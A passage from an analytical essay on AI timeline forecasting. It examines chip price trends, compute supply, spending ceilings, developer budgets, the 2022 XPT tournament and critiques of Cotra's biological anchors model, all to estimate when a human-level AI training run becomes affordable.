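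Newer factories also produce more, so their higher cost doesn't have to make chips more expensive. But manufacturers would find it hard to go back to smaller factories. The machines that print the finest patterns cost about €150 million each in 2021, and their maker, ASML, sold only 42 that year. Manufacturers have to buy whole machines, so a factory at half the price would make less than half as many chips. The difficulty of building smaller factories is a good reason to doubt a millionfold improvement over 50 years. It matters much less for the next decade, because a new factory would still cost only about 0.2 percent of world output in 2036.

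Kokotajlo replied to Barnett that forecasters need the price of computing for large AI runs, which can fall faster than the price of computing in general because AI chips can be specialized, exchange data with each other faster and use less precise numbers. He expected this advantage to last perhaps ten years.

Later measurements support him. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar bought 49 percent more performance each year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is the same rate over a longer period. Epoch AI's measure counts one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit operations, so it leaves out what developers gain by training with less precise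 numbers.

The table applies each rate to the worked example with a requirement of 10^34 FLOP, leaving Cotra's other growth rates unchanged and ignoring her ceiling on spending.

| Source | Chip price halves every | Improvement over 20 years | Date for 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, measured 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | about 3,000-fold | 2040 |
| Cotra | 2.5 years | 256-fold | 2042 |
| Barnett, middle of his range | 3.5 years | 52-fold | 2044 |
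| XPT superforecasters | 4.1 years | 29-fold | 2045 |

The measured trend covers only three years, and most of the gain came in the second half. Performance per dollar rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Data ending in mid-2024 would have made even Barnett look too optimistic.

The average price also overstates what the best-placed buyer pays. Google designs its own chips and pays manufacturing partners to make them, which avoids Nvidia's high profit margin. Its TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar, before counting Google's design costs. At the recent rate of improvement, the average would take more than two years to reach that level. The affordability date depends on the buyer who can get the most computation, so Google's costs matter more than the average buyer's.

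### When a buyer with money can't get chips

Buyers can pay the going price only if chips are available. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers attach to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, rather than the processors, limited chip production in 2025. By May 2026, memory accounted for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of this increase may be because newer chips carry more memory. If memory prices doubled and chip prices rose in line with component costs, a chip would cost 63 percent more, which would cancel more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

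Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run, but a shortage of it can delay the run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at the prices it assumes, out of a total of $490 million. Doubling the price of power would therefore add about 5% to 13% to the total. Getting enough power in one place is harder than paying for it. xAI appears to have run its Colossus data center mainly on mobile gas turbines while it trained Grok 4. A gigawatt data center uses about as much power as a million American homes, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that one takes about two years to build.

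A buyer who starts building only when the run becomes affordable would therefore finish at least two years later. To avoid the delay, the buyer has to order chips and power before knowing how well the next generation of models will work.

Chip supply also limits how many years training runs can keep growing at their recent pace. The computation used in the largest runs has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2025 had the computing power of about 3.2 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Grok 4's training run used about 3.5 percent of the computation those chips could do in three months. If both trends continue, that share will double every year, and by 2030 the largest run would need every AI chip sold worldwide in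 a quarter. Developers can train for longer or add older chips, but before long the growth of training runs would have to slow toward that of chip supply.

### One percent of GDP

Cotra based her spending ceiling on two American government projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. She expected transformative AI to be worth more than either, so she allowed a project 1 percent of GDP a year for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total. She assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as the computing for its final training run, which leaves 1 percent of a year's GDP for the run.

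The dollar figures below are for 2025, with an economy of $21 trillion in 2020 growing 3 percent a year.

| Basis | Whole project, share of one year's GDP | Final run at a fifth of the total | Final run in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1.7% | 0.34% | $83 billion |
| Apollo, peak years | 3.6% | 0.72% | $175 billion |
| Cotra's ceiling | 5% | 1% | $243 billion |

Cotra's assumption that a project costs five times its final training run is near the middle of her range of two to ten, and may be too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. If a project costs ten times its final run, the ceiling on spending for that run falls to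 half a percent of GDP. This would delay the predicted date by only a little over a year, because at Cotra's rates better chips and methods make up a factor of two in that time.

A more serious difficulty is that Cotra prices a run at roughly the cost of renting the chips while it lasts, but somebody has to buy them. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the cluster that trained Grok 4, contained over $7 billion of hardware in June 2025, 14 times the cost of the training run. At the same ratio, the $400 billion run that Cotra allows in 2042 would need $5.7 trillion of hardware, or about 14 percent of the American economy that year. A longer run would need fewer chips, and the owner could use the hardware for other work before and after. Her spending limit therefore makes sense only if the AI industry is already large enough by then to use that many chips.

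A government also paid for each of the two precedents, and a government could pay for AI too. A congressional advisory commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, according to an Epoch AI study of how large such a program could get. But private companies have paid for the largest training runs so far, and a company needs to expect a return.

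### What a buyer could expect to earn

How much a project is worth to a company depends on three estimates:

most worth spending = chance of success × value created × share the buyer keeps

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose human-level AI would create $100 trillion of value, about a year of the world's output, and its builder would keep a tenth, or $10 trillion. A 5 percent chance of success then justifies spending up to $500 billion on the project. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the builder can spend $100 billion on that run. A 0.1 percent chance of success justifies spending only $10 billion on the whole project.

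This ceiling can rise much faster than one based on GDP. If a company sees an impressive new model and raises its estimated chance of success from 0.1 percent to 5 percent, the amount worth spending rises 50-fold at once. Davidson assumes a change of this kind when investors "wake up", and *GATE* similarly calculates investment from expected benefits.

A company might still prefer to wait. Suppose the project above would cost $400 billion today. If chips improve 49 percent a year and methods improve threefold, it would cost about $90 billion next year. Going ahead now gives an expected profit of $100 billion, while waiting gives about $410 billion if no rival gets there first. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the whole prize to a rival within the year is more than about three in four.

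Rivalry can therefore make companies pay for a run sooner, but it also reduces what they can earn from it. If two companies succeed at about the same time, they have to compete on price, and customers keep more of the value. In the example, if the builder's share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the project is worth $50 billion instead of $500 billion. A government worried about a foreign rival might pay anyway, since it doesn't need to make a profit.

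The company also has to raise the money. A lender would get only repayment with interest, not a share of the $10 trillion, and a project with a 5 percent chance of success would usually fail to repay the loan. Lenders will therefore look mainly at whether the rest of the company's business could repay them. Cotra thought the largest technology companies, each worth close to $1 trillion when she wrote, could borrow 10 to 50 percent of their market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. She expected limits like this to make companies spend less than the expected profit would justify.

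Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to cover the difference by drawing on savings, borrowing or finding new investors. But in August, after studying Anthropic's plans for new data centers, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

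### What the largest runs have cost

Cotra expected a training run costing $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021, and $1 billion by 2025. Actual spending grew more slowly. Nana Bianca's *Charted* gives estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both released in 2023, and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million, or half what Cotra expected for that year.

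Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost in two ways. One multiplies 246 million hours of H100 use by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and the other adds the wear on xAI's own chips to the electricity bill. Both give $490 million, but they rely on the same estimate of chip-hours, which comes largely from xAI's vague public statements. Neither includes salaries or earlier experiments.

Cotra's forecast for the amount of computation was much better. Grok 4's run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the 4×10^26 she expected. It cost half as much as she had forecast, but each dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP, 2.5 times what she had assumed for 2025. In 2022 she had revised both figures. She thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was less likely after technology shares fell, and she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8×10^18, to allow for a better chip, the discounts large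 companies get, and developers keeping their chips busy more of the time. Based on the Grok 4 estimates, her revised figure for FLOP per dollar was nearly four times too high.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the first billion-dollar run should have come in early 2026. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks the costliest run in Epoch AI's database, found that the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. Growth in spending on single runs may have slowed, or developers may have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate it. The second seems more likely, because Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year.

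### Company budgets and plans to 2030

Even the largest run costs a small fraction of what the industry spends on AI chips. According to Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, buyers worldwide spent $39 billion on these chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Grok 4's run cost 0.25% of the 2025 total. Most of the chips do other work, such as running finished models for customers or testing ideas for new ones. The cost of the largest run could therefore rise a long way even if total spending stopped growing, provided a developer gave one run a larger share of its chips.

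Total spending is still growing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That money pays for buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud computing as well as chips.

Developers' revenue has grown even faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). At that rate, less than a week of Anthropic's revenue would cover a billion-dollar training run, though the company also has to pay for running its models out of that revenue.

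OpenAI projects that its computing will grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes these projections from an article in The Information about what its headline calls OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem.

The largest known AI data center, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the computing used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach about 2.8×10^28 FLOP by then. Hyperion would take about five months to complete such a run at the efficiency xAI achieved with Grok 4. A run that long is possible, but the next fivefold increase would need a much larger site or several sites working together.

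The recent trend in training costs would be hard to sustain through 2030. In Fortune (2024), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described a forecast of $140 billion for the most expensive run in 2030 as "a naive extrapolation". Starting from Grok 4 and multiplying the cost by 3.5 each year gives almost the same figure for the beginning of 2030. Cotra expected $5.7 billion. At Colossus's ratio of hardware cost to run cost, a $140 billion run would need about $2 trillion of hardware, ten times what buyers worldwide spent on AI chips in 2025. If the trend continued, the cost would pass Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP by the middle of 2030. At her own growth rate, it would not reach that ceiling until about 2042.

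### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Most participants in a large forecasting tournament expected far less spending than this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on risks to humanity. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts until the end of October. Each question that corresponds to an input in Cotra's model was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

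The table compares their median answers with Cotra's inputs and later estimates. The ranges are roughly 90 percent intervals. Cotra's doubling time for spending is 2.5 years here rather than two, to allow for slower growth after 2040.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Their range | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 in 2025 | 7×10^17 in 2024 | 3.6×10^17 to 1.5×10^18 | about 10^18 in 2025 |
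| Chip price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Costliest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $10 million to $70 million | $192 million by 2024, $490 million by 2025 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years | about 7 months |
| Requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years | about 8 months |

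Cotra's model gives a median date of 2050 for transformative AI with her own inputs, and about 2090 with the superforecasters' medians and her estimates of the computation required. The growth of spending accounts for more of this difference than any other input. The chance that someone can afford the run by 2050 falls from 46 percent to 20 percent. The median date is about 2065 using the most aggressive ends of the superforecasters' ranges and after 2100 using the most conservative.

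The superforecasters' estimates of spending were much too low. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, the year of the tournament, cost more than twice their median for the end of 2024. Gemini Ultra cost nearly three times the top of their range. Their forecast for later years was even worse. It started at $35 million in 2024 and doubled every 8.4 years, reaching $300 million by 2050. Grok 4 passed that amount in 2025.

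The forecasters' written arguments explain much of the error. Many started from the cost of recent runs, which they believed had been stuck near $10 million for several years, and multiplied it by a modest factor. They also mentioned cost-cutting at technology companies and a shortage of training text. Cotra had instead asked how much companies could afford and how much reason they would have to spend it. Her estimate for 2025 was double the actual figure, while theirs for 2024 was already less than a fifth of the actual figure.

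They did better on the price of computing, although five of the eight forecasters on one team used outdated data. Their figure of 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar is closer than either of Cotra's to what Grok 4's training run achieved. The match is partly luck, since they were asked about the retail price of a chip, not the cost of a complete run. They also expected methods to improve faster than Cotra did, but still underestimated the rate. They were asked only about image recognition, where a rate close to their forecast had held for years.

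The superforecasters didn't accept Cotra's model, so none of this shows that they were wrong about the date of transformative AI. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability for it by 2070 was 3.75 percent, while the model with their inputs gave about 35 percent. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow more than 15 percent in a year, and they may doubt that even human-level AI would do that. They gave a 13 percent chance that, by 2070, there would be AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that changes the world as much. Some of their answers were also inconsistent, because they gave only a 3 percent chance of such growth by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070.

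### If spending stops growing too soon

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown in computing would delay AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon for software tasks. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers improve methods by running experiments, which also take computing power. If computing grows more slowly, both training runs and methods therefore improve more slowly. The result is a simple rule:

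future growth of the time horizon = past growth × (future growth of computing ÷ past growth of computing)

All growth rates here are in orders of magnitude per year. If the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and the growth rate of computing halves, the time horizon will double every 14 months.

When they apply OpenAI's projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth in computing slows.

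The rule holds only if computing has a steady effect on time horizons. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models trained with ten times the computation had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and one slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude. The largest models gained somewhat less than the slope predicts. If that pattern is real, the delays are longer, with the one for week-long tasks rising from two years to seven.

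The model doesn't account for the chance that AI might speed up research enough to make up for scarce computing. Adding human researchers makes little difference to the result. If computing grows half as fast but the research staff keeps growing at OpenAI's recent rate, growth in the time horizon still slows by about 45 percent.

The starting trend also now looks too slow. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would give 16 hours in early 2027, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in early 2026. The forecast dates may therefore be too late, although a slowdown could still cause a delay of several years.

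The affordability date comes later if spending on the largest run stops growing. Suppose spending levels off when that run is still a thousandfold short of the requirement. If spending had continued to rise, with physical computation growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, developers would have closed the gap in about two and a half years. With spending flat, a dollar still buys 49 percent more computation each year, so closing the gap takes 4.6 years if methods keep improving threefold a year. If progress in methods depends on computing for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it slows to about 1.3-fold a year, and closing the gap takes about ten years.

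A spending limit should show up in orders for chips and data centers before it affects training runs, because large data centers take about two years to build. Chip prices would help show whether the limit is money or supply. If buyers are running out of money, chip makers will have to cut prices or leave chips unsold. If supply is the problem, prices and waiting times will rise even though buyers can still pay. Memory's growing share of chip costs fits a supply limit better than a shortage of money.

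Another warning sign would be developers' spending growing faster than their revenue, which makes debt harder to sustain. If computing costs kept growing three- to fourfold a year while revenue only doubled, a developer would need more outside money every year, and investors would need more confidence in future profits. If several data centers were canceled while interest rates rose for AI companies and chip prices fell, that would be strong evidence that buyers were close to the most they would pay.

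## Whether affording the training run is enough

Cotra's model gives the first year in which someone could pay for a transformative training run. Building the system requires more than money, and she listed reasons why it might arrive before or after that year.

A developer also needs data, environments for the system to practice in, and people to judge its work, and any of these could run short. Working out a training plan in detail tends to reveal new problems. For instance, the system might be too unreliable to use, or larger runs might stop producing the usual gains. Regulation, a global catastrophe or a collapse in funding could also stall research.

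Researchers might instead find a cheaper route. They might also build a system that is far better than people at some kinds of work and worse at others. Such a system could still transform the economy, and it would probably cost less to train than one with a person's balance of skills. Cotra also assumed that progress in chips and methods stops at a ceiling, when it is more likely to slow down.

She thought these reasons roughly canceled out at her median of 2052. She told Filan that they add considerable uncertainty to the date, but less than her uncertainty about the requirement, which spans 22 orders of magnitude.

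The balance depends on the year, though, because Cotra expected delays to matter more in the near future and cheaper routes to matter more late in the century. At the growth rates measured since 2020, a buyer can afford a training run of her medium-horizon median size in about 2031. That leaves about twenty fewer years to find shortcuts, collect data and solve engineering problems. A forecaster who adopts the faster rates therefore can't also assume that the two sets of reasons cancel out.

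### Whether there will be one decisive run

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's model "acts as if" computation were the only major obstacle, and says it probably isn't. He also doubts that anyone will train a single system on the hardest tasks in one "master run". He expects AI with narrow skills to make money first, which would attract researchers and investment. Wider use would also produce data about how people work with AI. Eventually some combination of systems would automate enough of science to be transformative.

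If he is right, no single purchase would produce human-level AI. The threshold would apply to the combined cost of many smaller runs, and some developers would have paid for their share years earlier.

Karnofsky still found the model useful for judging which dates would be surprising. He gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He supported the 2060 estimate by arguing that computation would be plentiful by then and that researchers would have had 40 years to deal with everything else. He warned that the 15 years to 2036 might be too short to assemble the right data and environments, even with enough computation.

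That warning now applies to the dates many forecasters consider most likely. It is weaker than when he wrote, because the money he expected has arrived early and developers can spend it on data and researchers as well as chips. In his summary of Cotra's report, he also thought her model was more likely to give dates that are too late than too early, since someone may find a much more efficient method than brute force.

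### Experiments, staff and failed attempts

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024: $3 billion on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so those for the last quarter are projections. The research figure is especially uncertain, because OpenAI spreads that spending over several years in its accounts and Epoch AI had to guess how many.

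Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. It assumes that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion for training and research.

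According to Denain and Wu, the rest of a developer's research budget pays for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models it never releases. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

Including these costs makes the predicted year of human-level AI later only if the forecast had left them out. A forecast that extends the trend in final-run costs needs no correction as long as the ratio of project cost to run cost stays the same, because developers are already paying for the experiments too. But a forecast that starts from the most a buyer would spend on a whole project has to allow for the other costs. Cotra allowed for a project costing five times its final run, whereas the ratio at OpenAI was about ten.

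Salaries add to that. A study of development costs, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, finds that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. If staff cost as much as all the computing, a project would cost about twenty times as much as its final run, or four times what Cotra allowed. In the worked example, that would add a delay of 1.5 years if effective compute grows at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster one. The true delay is probably shorter, because spending on chips has been growing so fast that salaries should become a smaller share of the cost.

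The first developer to reach human level may have to spend more on experiments than later ones. Denain and Wu reason that followers can learn from the leader which ideas work and put a larger share of their money into final runs. The evidence from the three companies they compare is inconclusive. Of the two followers, MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai spent about the same share as OpenAI. If MiniMax's video models are excluded, its share drops to about 12 percent, close to that of the other two companies.

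### Starting now or waiting for better chips

A buyer who can afford a run today might still wait, because next year's chips and methods will be better. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out the best time to start for a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. The computation it gets for each dollar by the deadline is

FLOP per dollar = H × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

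where H is what a dollar's worth of today's chips can do in a year, g is the rate at which chips improve, S is the starting date and T is the deadline, both in years from now. Starting later makes the middle factor larger and the last one smaller. The product is largest when the run lasts 1 ÷ g years, whatever the budget.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated g, the yearly rate of improvement, at 0.281 for chips alone, which makes 3.6 years the longest run worth doing. A developer that has to choose its methods at the start also gains from waiting for better methods, so the rates for chips and methods are added together. A later Epoch AI update used estimates that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold. As continuous growth rates, these add up to 1.4 a year, which shortens the longest run worth doing to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

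A developer with a deadline two years away can do 2 units of work if it starts at once, where a unit is one year of work with today's chips and methods. If it waits 12 months, it can do 4.1 units by the deadline, and if it waits 15 months, 4.3. Waiting 21 months leaves only three months to train, and the total falls to 2.9.

Developers seldom have a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has much the same effect. Many companies start runs at different times. In any given quarter, the company with the largest run will be the one whose run was closest to the best length, and any company that trained for much longer will have been overtaken. A developer that rents its chips has a reason to make the run even shorter, because it can wait for better chips and then rent many at once.

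This kind of waiting doesn't delay human-level AI. Suppose the required run would take three years with the chips and methods a developer can afford now. If the developer waits a year before starting, the run takes less than nine months at the rates above, so it finishes after about 21 months instead of 36. The calculation therefore limits how long a sensible run can be.

Whether it is worth waiting to save money depends on the risk of losing to a rival, as in the earlier example of a $400 billion project. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although its budget for research computing was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was unwilling to risk falling behind competitors by taking the time for a larger run.

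OpenAI could have afforded a bigger training run, but it chose a smaller one because that gave it a good enough product sooner. A forecast based on willingness to pay assumes that someone will do the largest affordable run. If human-level AI requires that run, a company under pressure to release something every few months might delay it, at least until smaller runs are no longer profitable.

The limit on run length also affects the affordability date. Training runs for the largest language models have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Runs should reach the limit in about May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will have to use more chips at once to keep training computation growing at the same rate. If they can't, the 2032 date in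 the worked example becomes about eight months later.

### Multiplying ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the best-known argument that many other things have to go right, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They ask whether, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten conditions for this, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. The last row of the table combines five of the ten conditions.

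| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Methods that can learn nearly any human task with realistic time and computation | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| A running cost below $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A huge increase in the production of chips and power | 46% |
| No long delay from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemic or depression | 38% |

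Multiplying the estimates gives 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't think any single estimate is extreme, and say the result is low because they are uncertain about so many things at once.

A reader objected in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that the conditions are correlated. If AI becomes cheap to run, for example, companies have more reason to build chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the correlation is strong, but said they had already allowed for it, since their 46 percent for chips and power assumes the earlier conditions are met and would otherwise be much lower. Their answer is sound in principle, because multiplying works for correlated events if each probability assumes that the earlier events happen. If two events each have even odds, the chance of both is 25 percent when they are unrelated, but 45 percent (50 percent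 times 90 percent) when the second is 90 percent likely given the first.

A critic in the same discussion made a more damaging objection, that most of the conditions aren't necessary. Success in one can make up for failure in another, since much better methods and much cheaper chips each reduce the need for the other. He compared the calculation to finding the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average.

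The affordability condition has the same structure. Suppose effective compute has to grow by six orders of magnitude, and that spending, chips and methods each have an independent, even chance of supplying at least two. A forecaster who requires all three to do so gets a probability of one in eight. But a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another, so the total has a one in two chance of reaching six if each is as likely to exceed two by a given amount as to fall short by that amount.

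Several of the conditions also concern cheap, widespread use rather than the first system. A laboratory can have human-level AI that costs $1,000 an hour and has no robot body. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the first such systems to be expensive and uneven in their abilities. If only the methods, faster learning and absence of delays are necessary, their figures give about 9 percent by 2043. That is probably still too low for AI that only has to do cognitive work, because they chose the figures for methods and faster learning with physical tasks in mind.

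Of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates, the one for running costs has held up worst. The critic reads them as saying that matching each firing of a synapse takes 1 million to 10 million FLOP, a million times what Cotra allowed. By that standard, matching the part of the brain that handles vision would take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, but AI already equaled people on a range of visual tests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they didn't think AI needed to simulate neurons precisely. They also doubted that chip production would grow enough, but worldwide spending on AI chips grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

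No one can score a forecast of 2043 yet, but that year is now far from what most forecasters expect, since the dates discussed in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Practice that takes time

Their second condition deserves more attention than the total, because it describes a delay that money might not remove. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point to self-driving cars, which learned more slowly than teenagers despite enormous investment. A Go program can play millions of games against itself with perfect scoring, but driving simulations are imperfect, so companies send out fleets of real cars and pay people to watch for mistakes. Running more copies has limited benefit when each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

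The critic thought this would add little time. He estimated that existing methods need about 10,000 rounds of practice, one after another, with a huge number of copies practicing in parallel in each. If a round takes an hour, the practice would take a little over a year. He also found it hard to think of physical tasks that give no useful feedback within an hour.

With his estimate of 10,000 rounds, training takes nine years if each round lasts eight hours, or about 11 months if both the AI and its environment can run ten times faster than real time. If it takes a month to see whether an attempt has worked, training takes more than 80 years even at ten times the speed. A larger budget would pay for more copies in each round but wouldn't shorten the rounds.

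Cotra's long horizons make training expensive for a related reason, and developers can respond to both problems by finding earlier signs of success. Reasoning models already learn from many parallel attempts, mostly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This makes 40 percent look too low for office work that can be checked quickly and reliably. It is much weaker evidence about running a company or a long research program, where results may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether they are good.

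### Choosing not to train

A developer that can pay for a training run may still decide not to start it, or may stop it partway, because it doubts it can control the resulting system. It may also finish the run but hold back the release, which doesn't change when the system first exists but delays revenue that would help pay for the next one. A human-level system could therefore exist for some time before anyone outside the company can use it or confirm what it can do.

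A pause by one company delays the first arrival only until a rival catches up. If the leader stops for six months and its closest competitor is two months behind, human-level AI comes at most two months later. A pause that covers every developer has no such limit. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have called for international work on the tools to manage the speed of development, in a statement listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

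Even if every developer stopped large training runs, the date would be delayed by less than the length of the halt, because some progress would continue. Suppose the halt lasts a year and budgets stay flat. If chips still improve 49 percent and methods threefold, the date moves back between four and five months compared with the faster growth in the worked example. If the halt also stops the experiments that lead to better methods, the delay is about ten months.

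### How long the delay could be

A developer that has its chips, data and methods ready when the training run becomes affordable needs only the time to train, probably three to nine months. Building a data center first adds about two years. If the project costs four times as much as the forecaster allowed for, making up the difference takes another seven months to a year and a half. At the high end, these delays total a little over four years, but they would partly overlap because researchers can run experiments during construction. A deliberate pause by one company would add no more delay than its lead over the closest rival.

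A forecaster could reasonably add one to three years to an affordability date in the early 2030s, which moves the 2032 date in the worked example to between 2033 and 2035. Cotra's choice to add nothing is still defensible for a date around 2050. The forecaster should also leave some probability for arrival before the affordability date, in case someone finds a cheaper route, and some for a delay of ten years or more. A delay that long is most plausible if learning professional work requires feedback that takes months.

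If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2036, a forecaster who expected the training run to be affordable in 2032 won't know whether something besides computation was missing or the run needed more computation than estimated. Developers' spending would help distinguish the two. If they keep their largest runs well below what they can afford and spend the difference on data, practice environments and testing, computation has probably stopped being the main obstacle. If they put every chip they can get into larger runs, and each run brings clear gains on professional work, the estimate was probably too low.
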